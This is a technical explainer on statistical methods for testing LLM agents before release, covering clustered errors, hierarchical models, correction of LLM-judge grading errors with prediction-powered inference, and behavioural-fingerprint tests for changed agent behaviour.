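With few groups, clustered standard errors tend to be too small. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum. It reports that with 11 to 20 groups, tests designed to be wrong at most 5% of the time are wrong 8% to 12% of the time. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* has only 15 tasks, so it checks its results against a t distribution, which raises the usual multiplier from 1.96 to 2.14. It still calls its intervals approximate. These warnings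 apply to claims about a wider population of tasks, not to claims about the fixed suite alone.

### How a good mean hides a broken scenario

Suppose 49 scenarios each have a pass rate of 97% and the refund scenario fails every time. The mean pass rate is 95.1%. With 20 runs per scenario, a typical result is 951 successes in 1,000 runs. The standard error is 0.7 points if the runs are treated as independent and 2.0 points if they are clustered by scenario. Even with the clustered standard error, the interval runs from about 91% to 99%, so the suite passes a 90% requirement although the agent fails every refund run.

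A regression test on the mean has the same weakness. If refunds worked 97% of the time in the old version and never work in the new one, the mean falls by only 1.9 points, well within a 5-point margin. A test of the refund scenario alone would catch the problem. If the required rate is 90%, 20 failures in 20 runs give a p-value of 10⁻²⁰, which is significant under any practical correction.

Testing each scenario separately can miss a small drop across all of them. If all 50 scenarios fall from 95% to 90%, with 20 runs per version on each, Fisher's exact test detects the drop in a given scenario only about 2% of the time, even without a correction for multiple testing. The drop in the suite mean is more than four standard errors if the claim is limited to these 50 scenarios. A harness should therefore test the mean and check every scenario for a severe failure.

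### Sharing information between scenarios

A hierarchical model is a compromise between testing scenarios separately and averaging them. It assumes that the scenarios' pass rates come from a common distribution, which it estimates from the whole suite. In the beta-binomial version, that distribution is a beta distribution with mean μ and concentration d, where a larger d means that the scenarios are more alike. If μ and d are known, the estimate for a scenario with k successes in r runs is

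(k + dμ) / (r + d)

This is like adding d runs at the suite's average rate, μ. With μ = 90% and d = 20, a scenario with 3 successes in 5 runs has an estimated pass rate of 84%, while one with 60 in 100 has an estimate of 65%. The first estimate moves most of the way to the average because a poor result in five runs could easily be bad luck, while the second stays close to the observed 60%. In practice the model estimates μ and d together with the pass rates, and the uncertainty in all of them widens the intervals.

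Bowyer and colleagues simulated small benchmarks with grouped questions and found that both ordinary and clustered normal intervals missed their stated coverage. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian beta-binomial model achieved the stated coverage at every sample size. However, their main simulation drew its data from the same model, which gave the method an advantage it may not have on real test suites.

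*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) recommends hierarchical models when some tasks have far fewer questions than others. In its example, the two models being compared really differ over three tasks, but the bootstrap interval for the difference runs from −5.9 to +1.0 points, mainly because one small task adds a lot of noise. The interval includes zero, so the result is inconclusive. A hierarchical model helps by reducing the noise from the small task.

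Larger versions can separate several sources of variation. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits one statistical model to 29,923 results from 54 LLMs and 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks, to distinguish lasting differences between LLMs from cases where a particular LLM and scaffold happen to work well together on one benchmark. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses related statistical models to estimate each question's difficulty, which can help a tester find unusually hard scenarios.

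Sharing information between scenarios is risky for a release test because it pulls a broken scenario's estimated pass rate towards the average. With the numbers above, a scenario that fails all five of its runs has an estimated pass rate of 72%. The model is useful for estimating the suite mean and for deciding which scenarios to run more, but a scenario that must work needs its own test.

### Strict limits for critical scenarios

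Most suites contain a few scenarios whose failure would block a release and many that matter only in total. Suppose the support agent must never send a refund to the wrong customer or reveal another customer's address, while the other 48 scenarios cover routine requests. The company can require each critical scenario to pass its own test and the other 48 to pass a single test on their mean. With three tests instead of 50, each test needs 96.7% power rather than 99.8% to give the suite a 90% chance of passing. The tests still need no multiple-testing correction for wrong passes, because the suite passes only if all three do.

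Critical scenarios can also have stricter requirements. Showing a pass rate above 99% takes 299 runs without a failure, but an agent has a 96.7% chance of achieving that only if it fails about once in 8,900 runs. A good agent is more likely to pass a larger test that tolerates a few failures.

For fail verdicts, the tester can give critical scenarios a larger share of α. If α is 5% in total, each critical scenario might get 1% and each of the other 48 about 0.06%. A serious failure then needs less evidence to block the release, and the limit on wrong fail verdicts still holds for the whole suite. The FDA guidance allows unequal shares if the researchers fix them in advance. It also warns that a combined measure can improve while its most important component gets worse, as happened with the suite mean when refunds broke.

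### The share of inconclusive verdicts

A suite can have very few wrong verdicts because most of its verdicts are inconclusive. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, measured this problem by replaying published results from four agent benchmarks, which show the tasks each agent solved. Huang revealed the results in many random orders and checked whether part of a benchmark supported the same conclusion about two agents as the full benchmark.

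At each point, the rule could conclude that one agent beat the other by more than a chosen threshold, conclude that it didn't, or leave the comparison unresolved. It reached a conclusion only if at least 95% of bootstrap resamples agreed and the revealed tasks covered every required group, such as each code repository. A partial run counted as sufficient if it met four limits:

- at most 5% wrong conclusions when the full benchmark showed no sufficient lead
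- at most 5% wrong conclusions when it did show one
- at most 5% of comparisons decided before the tasks covered the groups
- at most 25% of comparisons left unresolved

Huang tested shares of the tasks from 5% to 95%, in steps of 5 points. The smallest sufficient shares were:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Any lead | Lead above 5 points | Lead above 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Operating apps through code | 15% | 15% | 15% |
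| τ-bench | Customer service | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software issues | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | Software issues | None up to 95% | 55% | 35% |

On SWE-bench Verified, a quarter of the tasks was enough to meet the limits on errors and coverage when any lead counted, however small, but the rule left 93.6% of the comparisons unresolved. On SWE-bench Lite, it left 55.9% unresolved with a quarter of the tasks and 27.3% with 95% of them.

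The low error rates are possible because Huang divides the number of wrong conclusions by the total number of comparisons, including unresolved ones. If a rule decides only 6.4% of comparisons, nearly four in five of its conclusions could be wrong without exceeding a 5% limit. Huang's rule did much better, with error rates of at most 1.4% in one set of checks, but the 5% limit alone doesn't guarantee that.

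Some of the unresolved cases come from the coverage rule rather than statistical uncertainty. When Huang required one task fewer from each repository, 75% of SWE-bench Lite was enough. Dropping such requirements altogether can be worse. On τ-bench, running the cheapest quarter of the tasks first cost only 11.5% of the full price, but it missed required groups every time and four of the five real leads above 5 points.

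The percentages don't transfer directly to other suites. The τ-bench result is based on only four agents, and the replay ignores variation between reruns because it treats the recorded outcomes as fixed. When any lead counts, however small, the "correct" answer can depend on a single task that might have had a different outcome in another run.

A suite report should state how many scenarios passed, failed and stayed inconclusive, and the tester should set a limit on the inconclusive share before the first run. The expected share depends on the number of runs. In a suite of 50 scenarios with 50 runs each and a required pass rate of 85%, an agent with a true pass rate of 90% in every scenario will get about 44 inconclusive verdicts. If that is above the limit, the tester can add runs or test the mean pass rate of the less important scenarios instead of testing each one separately.

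## Correcting for a grader that makes mistakes

Every calculation so far has assumed that the grader is always right. That is reasonable when the grader is a few lines of code that check a database for a refund, but riskier when it is an LLM judge, another language model that reads the agent's work and decides whether it succeeded. The test then measures how often the judge accepts a run, which can differ from the agent's pass rate if the judge accepts some bad runs and rejects some good ones.

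### How grading errors change the pass rate

Let p be the agent's true pass rate, s the share of good runs that the grader accepts, and c the share of bad runs that it rejects. The grader accepts a share s of the good runs and a share 1 − c of the bad ones, so the pass rate that the tester observes in the long run is

q = p·s + (1 − p)(1 − c)

With s = 0.95 and c = 0.80, this simplifies to q = 0.20 + 0.75p:

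| True pass rate | Observed in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 57.5% |
| 70% | 72.5% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 87.5% |
| 100% | 95% |

This grader overstates the pass rate of agents whose true pass rate is below 80% and understates it for agents above 80%. At 80%, the two kinds of error cancel out. Even a perfect agent has a measured pass rate of only 95%, so no agent could meet a 96% requirement.

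Bhardwaj gives a shorter formula that multiplies the agent's probability of being correct by the grader's. This leaves out the bad runs that the grader wrongly accepts. For an agent that is correct 70% of the time, the product is 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5%, and the missing term adds 0.30 × 0.20 = 6 points. Under the product formula, grading errors could only lower an agent's measured pass rate.

Grading errors also make regressions harder to detect. They multiply every difference in pass rate by s + c − 1, which is 0.75 here, so a true fall from 80% to 70% appears as a fall from 80% to 72.5%. Detecting a difference three-quarters the size takes about 1/0.75², or 1.8, times as many runs. The exact factor here is 1.7 because the observed results vary slightly less than the true ones, so a one-sided test with α = 5% and 90% power needs 548 runs per version instead of 317.

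More runs can make up for the smaller difference, but they can't remove the bias. Suppose an agent has a true pass rate of 92%, the requirement is 90%, and the grader accepts an average of 89% of the agent's runs. As the number of runs grows, the interval narrows around 89% instead of 92%, which makes a wrong fail more likely. Under the Wilson rule with a 95% interval, the chance of a wrong fail is about 8% with 100 runs, 19% with 1,000 and 91% with 10,000.

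### Inverting the formula

A tester who knows s and c can solve the formula for p:

p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

For an observed rate of 72.5%, this gives (0.725 − 0.20)/0.75 = 70%. The correction comes from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. In practice, the tester has to estimate s and c from runs that people have also labelled. With n runs marked by the judge, m₁ good runs labelled by hand and m₀ bad ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

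[q(1 − q)/n + p²·s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − p)²·c(1 − c)/m₀] / (s + c − 1)²

Suppose the judge accepts 290 of 400 runs, and the estimates of s and c come from 100 good and 50 bad runs. The 95% intervals are:

| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Judge's marks taken as true | 68.1% to 76.9% |
| Corrected, s and c known exactly | 64.2% to 75.8% |
| Corrected, s and c estimated | 61.7% to 78.3% |

The interval that accounts for the uncertainty in s and c is nearly twice as wide as the uncorrected one. Even with unlimited runs, that uncertainty would extend it 6 points either side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues also adjust the formula for small samples and recommend a small pilot to decide how to divide the labels between good and bad runs. For an agent that nearly always succeeds, the estimate of s matters most, because p² is much larger than (1 − p)².

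Dividing by s + c − 1 magnifies every error in the inputs. If the judge accepts 90% of good runs and 70% of bad ones, the divisor is 0.2 and errors grow fivefold. The correction also assumes that s and c are the same for the labelled runs as for the test runs. The share of good runs can differ between the two sets, which is useful when the labelled runs come from an older collection.

### Prediction-powered inference

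Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids estimating s and c separately. It measures the judge's overall bias on a random sample of the runs being tested. For example:

1. The judge marks 1,100 runs.
2. The tester draws 100 of these at random, and people label them without seeing the judge's marks.
3. On the other 1,000 runs, the judge accepts 725, or 72.5%.
4. On the 100 labelled runs, the judge accepts 73, but only 69 are good. It has accepted 7 bad runs and rejected 3 good ones, so its estimated bias is +4 points.
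5. The corrected pass rate is 72.5% − 4% = 68.5%.

The standard error has one part for the 1,000 marks and another for the estimated bias. To calculate the second part, the tester scores each wrongly accepted run as +1, each wrongly rejected run as −1 and each correctly marked run as 0. These scores have a variance of 0.0984, so the standard error is

√(0.725 × 0.275/1,000 + 0.0984/100) = 0.034

The 95% interval is 61.8% to 75.2%. With the 100 human labels alone, it would be 59.9% to 78.1%, so adding the judge's marks narrows it by about a quarter.

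With a poor judge, this procedure can be less precise than the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the judge's marks a weight λ between 0 and 1:

corrected rate = human average on the labelled runs + λ × (judge's average on the other runs − judge's average on the labelled runs)

Setting λ = 1 gives the calculation above, while λ = 0 ignores the judge. PPI++ estimates the best weight from the data, which here is about 0.72. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the human labels, then h labels among N runs are worth about

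h / (1 − ρ²(1 − h/N))

labels without a judge. In the example, ρ² is 0.58, so the 100 labels are worth about 211. With unlimited runs they would be worth 238, so any further precision has to come from more labels or a better judge.

### Why high agreement is not enough

Researchers often check a judge against a small set of human labels, report high agreement, and then run ordinary tests on the judge's scores. Arawjo simulated this practice on two or more conditions with no true difference between them. The simulated judges had random errors of various sizes, as well as biases modelled on known faults, such as favouring one group. The main simulation covered nine statistical tests, each under 2,046 settings with 200 repetitions per setting, using 15, 30 or 80 human labels.

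With a 5% limit on false positives, tests on the raw scores gave them 15% to 17% of the time on average, depending on the test. Tests corrected with a version of PPI++ adapted to small samples gave them 4% to 5% of the time. On real judges' scores, the raw tests gave false positives 57% to 97% of the time, while the corrected tests stayed between 4% and 6%. The range for the raw tests is a worst case, because Arawjo deliberately used a different judge for each group. A team with a single judge should expect fewer false positives from raw scores.

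On five-point rating scales, the false positive rate was highest when a standard measure of agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". A likely reason is that large random errors hide a judge's bias, so when those errors are smaller, even a small bias becomes statistically significant. For pass-or-fail marks, higher agreement lowered the risk, but in one setting the false positive rate was still about 37% at a Cohen's κ of 0.81 (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

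In an example with real data, six judges rated 860 student essays on four topics. On a sample of essays, their average rating agreed with human raters with κ = 0.66. A test for a difference between topics gave p = 0.0002 on the judges' raw ratings but p = 0.47 on human ratings of all the essays. The judges had rated one topic too high and another slightly too low. Correcting their ratings with 30 human labels per topic raised the p-value to 0.31.

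Arawjo recommends correcting the scores however high the agreement is, and gives these rules of thumb:

- With ρ² of at least 0.4, the judge makes the human labels worth about 1.5 times as many. Below 0.2, it isn't worth using.
- Each condition needs at least 15 human labels, and preferably 30 or more.
- The labelled runs must be a random sample. To compare two versions on the same tickets, people have to label both versions' runs on each sampled ticket.
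- The tester must not use the labelled runs to improve the judge's prompt, since the judge would then look more accurate on them than on the rest.

These minimums keep the error rate near its limit, but they don't give a test much power. With ρ² = 0.4, 30 labels among 300 runs are equivalent to about 47 labels, far too few for a 5-point margin.

When the judge agrees with every label in a small sample, PPI estimates its bias as exactly zero, with no uncertainty. But after 30 correct marks, the judge's error rate could still be nearly 10%. To account for this uncertainty, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary labelled runs per condition, one wrongly accepted and one wrongly rejected.

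### When errors depend on the agent version

Using the same judge for two versions seems to make the comparison fair, because any bias should affect both equally. That only works if s and c are the same for both versions. Suppose the old version has a true pass rate of 80%, and the judge has s = 0.95 and c = 0.80 on its runs. The new version succeeds only 75% of the time, but its failures look more convincing, so the judge rejects only 60% of them. The observed rates are then

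old: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 80%

new: 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 81.25%

A 5-point drop looks like a small improvement. Correcting the new version's score with the old values of s and c gives 81.7%, which makes this error slightly worse.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested how often this happens with real agents, using three datasets:

- **SWE-bench Verified:** code patches from 35 configurations of mini-SWE-agent, a simple coding agent, on 250 software issues. Automated tests determined the true outcome. Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions in advance.
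- **τ-bench:** customer-service conversations by agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, on 155 tasks with four attempts each. The final database state determined the outcome.
- **AgentRewardBench:** 1,106 recorded runs of four web agents, labelled by experts and already scored by 15 automated graders, 14 of them based on language models.

On the first two datasets, the judges were GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5. For SWE-bench, they saw the issue and the patch but not the test results. An outage stopped Claude partway through, so the main SWE-bench analysis uses the other three judges.

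Li wrote down five hypotheses before requesting the judges' verdicts. Li added the last two in the table below after analysing AgentRewardBench but before reading any verdicts from the other datasets. The plan is in a private repository, so outsiders can't check this order.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| A judge's errors depend on the agent, even for the same task and outcome | Yes for all three judges on SWE-bench and all four on τ-bench, but only 5 of 14 model-based graders on AgentRewardBench, short of the planned half |
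| These errors distort comparisons between versions | Detectable in 32 of 60 comparisons on SWE-bench (20 pairs, three judges) |
| Correcting with the old version's error rates leaves more than half of the error | Yes; the correction increased the average error on all three datasets |
| Checking both versions on a random sample of tasks gives valid intervals, but judges help less with differences than with single pass rates | Yes, though very small samples gave intervals that were too narrow |
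| Showing the judge the agent's closing message makes it accept more failures | No increase detected |
| Judges are more likely to accept a failure from a stronger agent | Yes on SWE-bench |
| Judges are more likely to accept a failure on tasks that other agents solved | No; on SWE-bench they were less likely to |

GPT-5 mini and Gemini each accepted about 66% of a typical agent's failed patches, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%. Gemini's rate ranged from 7.5% to 95% depending on the agent. On the same issues, the judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. Li later found the same pattern in eight configurations of another coding agent, OpenHands, on the same issues. These are correlations, but they matter for release tests because a new version is usually meant to be stronger, so a judge may accept more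 of its failed patches.

In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved to a newer scaffold and a higher effort setting. The automated tests showed a change of −0.4 points, with a 95% interval of −5.2 to +4.4. GPT-5 mini's verdicts implied a gain of 8.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's a gain of 9.6, both statistically significant. Across the 60 comparisons, the judges' verdicts showed a significant improvement eight times when the tests were inconclusive, and missed three improvements that the tests established. The judges' verdicts never significantly reversed a difference that the tests established.

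There was one such reversal on τ-bench. On retail tasks, the Claude agent succeeded 9 points more often than the GPT-4o agent, but by GPT-6 Sol's verdicts the GPT-4o agent was 17.8 points better. The written policy forbids calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. The Claude agent often broke this rule, and when GPT-6 Sol rejected that agent's successful conversations, it cited the rule about a third of the time. The database check ignores the rule, so GPT-6 Sol was applying a stricter definition of success. A company might prefer the stricter definition, but it has to choose one before the test.

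Reusing the old version's error rates was worse than no correction in 59 of the 60 SWE-bench comparisons, and raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The correction divides by s + c − 1, which was typically only 0.19 to 0.38 for these judges, so it magnified both random error and the differences between versions. Random error alone doesn't explain the result. In simulations with judges whose errors did not depend on the agent, the correction multiplied the error by at most about 2, compared with 5.2 in the real data.

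A tester can check whether two versions can safely share a correction by labelling runs of both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends reporting the difference in s + c − 1 between the versions, with a confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against a shared correction, but if there are only a few labels, one that includes zero is weak reassurance.

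Li recommends a paired audit instead. The tester draws tasks at random, establishes the true outcome of both versions on each task, and applies PPI++ to the differences. This method is valid no matter how the judge's errors differ between versions. In simulated SWE-bench audits of 80 tasks, its 95% intervals contained the true difference 94% of the time, compared with 80% for intervals based on the judges alone.

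However, the judges saved very little labelling, narrowing the average interval only from 14.9 to 14.2 points. The two versions mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, and the correlation between judged and true differences was typically 0.21, a ρ² of about 0.05 and far below Arawjo's minimum of 0.2. A judge that helps estimate one version's pass rate can therefore be almost no help in comparing that version with the next.

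### Code checks, repeated judging and human labels

Code checks are the best choice when code can express the success criterion, and Bhardwaj recommends them where possible. They are cheap to run and always give the same run the same mark, but they can be systematically wrong. For example, a check for a refund in the database will accept a run in which the agent issued the right refund but told the customer the wrong amount. Software tests can also reject valid solutions. In Li's study, a separate model that saw the official solution reviewed a sample of patches that had failed the tests but that most judges accepted, and it disputed the test result for 23% of them. Some of the judges' apparent errors may therefore be errors in the tests, though no human engineer has checked the disputed cases yet.

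For LLM judges, Bhardwaj suggests averaging several evaluations of the same run. This reduces random errors. When Li had the judges re-evaluate the same 100 patches, 86% to 91% of the verdicts stayed the same. If each judgment has an independent 20% chance of accepting any bad run, a majority vote of three lowers this to 10.4%, and a vote of five to 5.8%. But if the 20% consists of particular runs that the judge accepts every time, the error stays at 20% however many judgments the tester collects. For a bad run that the judge accepts 60% of the time, a majority vote of three raises the chance of acceptance to 64.8%. Repeated judgments of a run still count as one run because they provide no new information about how the agent varies.

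Combining different judges helps only if their biases differ. On τ-bench, requiring three of the four judges to accept a conversation reduced the error in the comparison to 2.7 points for airline tasks and 0.5 for retail. On SWE-bench, the judges tended to err in the same direction, and a majority vote of three judges had an average error of 4.3 points, slightly more than that of a typical single judge.

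Human labels are necessary when the criterion is a matter of judgment, but people make mistakes too. Two experts agreed on 89% of the AgentRewardBench runs that both labelled. Suppose the person who marked the correct queues in the ticket-routing test got 3% of them wrong. An agent that really routes 95% of tickets correctly would then score about 92%, and its chance of passing, which requires 416 correct tickets out of 450, would fall from 99% to about 45%. This is why the specification has a second person relabel a sample of the tickets.

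## Detecting changed behaviour when the pass rate stays the same

Even a perfect grader reduces each run to a single mark, which doesn't show which tools the agent called or in what order, how many steps it took, what the run cost or how the agent worded its reply. Suppose the old version of the support agent looks up the order, checks the refund policy and issues the refund, while the new version skips the policy check. If every order in the test is eligible for a refund, both versions pass every run. The difference will matter when a customer asks for a refund that the policy forbids.

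Agents with nearly equal scores often behave differently. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) compared 60 pairs of coding agents. The agents in each pair used the same scaffold with different models, and their success rates differed by at most one percentage point. Every pair differed significantly on at least two of six measures, which included the number of actions, the share of actions spent exploring the code and the number of test runs.

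Successful runs also vary in quality. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) scored 1,136 successful coding runs by comparing each with several other successful runs on the same task, so that a valid alternative route would not count as a fault. It classed 10.7% as "lucky passes", with faults such as blind retries or missing checks. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models. A low score means the agent worked in a disorderly way, but it doesn't show that its code is worse.

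### How repeatable an agent's actions are

Before comparing two versions, a tester needs to know how much one version varies from run to run. In the study of six models and 19 tasks described earlier, Yagubyan compared every pair of the ten runs that a model made on a task, using two measures:

- **Tool sequence similarity** is 1 minus the number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one list of tool names into the other, divided by the length of the longer list.
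- **Argument consistency** is the number of argument values that two runs share at the same step, divided by the number of distinct values in either run, averaged over steps and pairs of runs.

Suppose one run looks up the order, checks the policy and issues the refund, while another skips the policy check. Their tool sequence similarity is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. Now suppose two refund calls have the same order number and amount but give the reasons "damaged" and "arrived broken". They share two of four distinct values, so their argument consistency is 0.5.

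Tool sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency 0.69. The final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

The gap between 0.87 and 0.69 is hard to interpret because tool sequence similarity and argument consistency have different scales. Changing one of two tools gives a similarity of 1/2, but changing one of two arguments gives a consistency of 1/3. An extra call at the start of a three-step run lowers tool sequence similarity only to 0.75, but it can lower argument consistency to zero because every later call is then compared with the wrong one. Yagubyan lists this alignment problem as a limitation.

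Yagubyan also found that agents with more consistent tool sequences were correct more often. Model-task pairs with a sequence similarity of at least 0.90 were correct in 90.2% of runs, compared with 61.2% for the others. Argument consistency had no significant relation to correctness. The grading accounts for part of the link between sequence similarity and correctness, because a run is marked wrong if the agent omits a required tool, and omitting a tool in only some runs also lowers similarity. Consistency can't replace a grader, because an agent that makes the same mistake every time has perfect similarity.

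### Feature vectors and Hotelling's T² test

AgentAssay, the framework by Bhardwaj, turns the trace of each run (its full record) into a list of 14 numbers, called a feature vector or behavioural fingerprint. The numbers come from six groups:

- the share of steps that use each tool
- the number of steps, the depth of nested tool calls and the number of branches
- the length and complexity of the final output
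- the share of steps spent on each type of action, such as reasoning or calling a tool
- whether any step failed, and how often the agent recovered
- the total cost and the average cost per step

The tester runs both versions, computes a vector for each run and averages the vectors for each version. Hotelling's T² test then checks whether the two averages are further apart than chance would explain. With n₁ and n₂ runs and average vectors f̄₁ and f̄₂, the statistic is

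T² = n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) · (f̄₁ − f̄₂)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f̄₁ − f̄₂)

S is the pooled covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies within a version and which features vary together. With d features, the test rejects the null hypothesis of equal averages when

T² > (n₁ + n₂ − 2)d/(n₁ + n₂ − d − 1) · F

where F is the 1 − α quantile of the F distribution with d and n₁ + n₂ − d − 1 degrees of freedom.

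For two features, let a and b be the differences between the versions, measured in standard deviations, and let ρ be the correlation between the features. The statistic is then

T² = n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) · (a² − 2ρab + b²)/(1 − ρ²)

Suppose each version runs 20 times, with these results:

| | Steps | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Old version's average | 8.0 | 1,000 |
| New version's average | 8.5 | 970 |
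| Standard deviation within each version | 1.0 | 100 |

With a = 0.5, b = −0.3 and a correlation of 0.8, T² = 10 × 0.58/0.36 = 16.1. The threshold at α = 5% is 6.7, and the p-value is about 0.001. Separate t-tests on the two features would not detect the change, with p-values of 0.12 and 0.35. The joint test detects it because runs with more steps normally contain more text, but the new version takes more steps and writes less. If the new version had written 1,030 tokens on average, T² would be 2.8, which is below the threshold.

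The test needs many runs per feature. With all 14 features, it needs at least 16 runs in total to work at all. With ten runs per version, the threshold is about 230 for 14 features, compared with 7.6 for two. AgentAssay therefore combines the features into a few principal components that together account for at least 95% of the variation. Three to eight were enough in Bhardwaj's preliminary experiments. Combining the features also avoids having to invert the full matrix S, which is impossible because the shares of action types always add up to 1. But this step can discard a feature that rarely varies, such as the use of a dangerous tool, even if the versions differ in that feature.

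The test also assumes that the features are roughly normal and that their covariance is the same in both versions and stable during the test. A few very long runs often skew costs, and an error flag can only be 0 or 1. Larger samples make this non-normality less of a problem. If the new version varies more than the old one and has fewer runs, the test can give false alarms more often than α allows.

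Some regressions leave the vector unchanged. It counts tools but doesn't record their order or arguments, so a version that refunds the wrong amount through the usual steps looks normal. Bhardwaj argues that the vector test needs no more runs than a pass-rate test because the pass rate is one of the features, but the published list of features doesn't include it. So a tester still needs the pass-rate test.

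### Permutation tests on outputs

A permutation test doesn't need normal data and can compare the texts themselves. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, describe one for checking whether a new prompt or model changes a system's outputs:

1. Collect the same number of outputs from each version.
2. Convert each output into a vector with an embedding model, which gives texts of similar meaning similar vectors. The similarity of two outputs is the cosine of the angle between their vectors.
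3. Compute the similarities between pairs of old outputs, and between pairs with one old and one new output.
4. Measure how far apart these two sets of similarities are. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions.
5. Pool all the outputs, divide them at random into two groups of the original size and recompute the distance. Repeat this many times.

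The p-value comes from the same formula as in the permutation test on pass rates. If 12 of 999 shuffles give a distance at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is 0.013.

The tester has to shuffle the outputs because each one contributes to many similarities, which are therefore correlated. The test again assumes that the labels "old" and "new" are interchangeable if the versions behave identically. A server change between the old and new runs breaks this assumption. A non-significant result means only that the test detected no difference in the chosen similarity measure.

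The choice of measure can decide whether a change is statistically significant. Rauba and colleagues added instructions such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian" to a medical question. In one comparison, two of the eight roles changed the answers significantly when measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, but all eight did when measured by energy distance. The paper's summary still describes significance as consistent across measures. In another comparison, one embedding model gave three significant results and three other models gave eight each. The extra detections may be real, because even "Act as a doctor" can slightly alter the wording of the answers. Before the first run, the tester should settle on a measure that responds to differences that matter.

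The same approach works for actions. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) compare the average similarity of action sequences within each condition with the average similarity between conditions. They compute the difference for each task and test the average over tasks. One of their similarity measures uses only the share of each action, and another also uses the sequence. Only the second can distinguish an agent that issues a refund and then looks up the customer's order from one that does the same steps in reverse, because the shares are identical.

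### What AgentAssay's experiment detected

Bhardwaj compared pass-rate tests with feature vectors on ten pairings of four models and three scenarios (online shopping, customer support and code generation), with 25 repetitions of each method per pairing. This is the same experiment that produced the 78% saving from early stopping. The results table gives these detection rates:

| Method | Average number of new runs | Detection rate |
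|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, fixed number of runs | 100 | 0.00 |
| Pass rate, sequential test | 22 | 0.00 |
| Feature vectors, sequential test | 20.3 | 0.86 |
| Feature vectors, with the number of runs based on measured variation | 20.3 | 0.86 |
| Full system, using stored traces | 0 | 0.94 |

The paper's text and table are inconsistent. One passage reports that basing the number of runs on measured variation raised the detection rate from 0.79 to 0.80, and a figure also shows 79%. The same passage gives a rate of 0.98 for the full system.

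Every run in this experiment succeeded, so the pass-rate tests correctly reported no drop. Bhardwaj did not inject any regressions and says experiments that do so are still in preparation. The 0.86 therefore measures sensitivity to differences in behaviour, and the experiment provides no evidence that the method detects harm.

It is also unclear what the method detected, because Bhardwaj's description of the experiment includes no change between the two sets of runs. If the agents and their models were the same in both, a valid test with α = 5% would report a difference about 5% of the time, and the detections behind the 86% rate would all be false alarms. The 0.94 obtained with no new runs can't apply to a new version, because testing a new version for regressions requires running it, as Bhardwaj acknowledges elsewhere in the paper.

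### False alarms

A tester can measure the false-alarm rate by comparing an agent with itself. Badertdinov and Golubev repeatedly split each agent's runs into two halves and tested the halves against each other:

| Measures that differ significantly | Same agent, two halves | Different agents with equal scores |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of six | 30.5% | 100% |
| At least two | 6.4% | 100% |
| At least three | 0.8% | 96.7% |

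If a difference in any one of the six measures raised an alarm, an unchanged agent would trigger one nearly a third of the time. Requiring three measures to differ nearly eliminates these false alarms, but could miss a large change in a single measure.

This check covers only random variation. A change in a model's output style is a real difference, but it still causes a false alarm if the tester wants to know whether the agent got worse. Suppose the only change in the example with 20 runs per version is that the model ends every reply with a polite 100-token paragraph. T² is then 27.8, higher than in the original example, although the agent handles every refund as before. Working style also differs in newer models. Badertdinov and Golubev found that the share of test commands with a quiet-output option rose from 22.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 99.8% with Opus 5.

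Changes to servers can have the same effect. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that regularly sends 800 short requests to a model service and applies a permutation test to the replies. In controlled trials, it detected a new model version, different serving software and lower numerical precision at the next check. It needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In real use, one alarm coincided with a hardware switch that the provider confirmed. Another provider's service triggered an alarm at almost every check. None of these alarms shows whether the replies got better or worse.

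Bhardwaj suggests reusing recorded runs of the old version, so that only the new version needs fresh runs. This saves about half the cost, but the two versions' runs can no longer be interleaved, so changes by the provider are more likely to cause false alarms.

### How a difference in behaviour can affect the verdict

A significant difference in behaviour is a good reason to read traces. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) uses the structure of traces to choose which runs people should review and to suggest why runs failed. For the support agent, the tester would start with the new version's runs whose tool sequences differ most from the old version's. If the traces show a missing policy check, the tester can write a scenario in which the policy forbids the refund, and the ordinary pass-rate test will then detect the fault.

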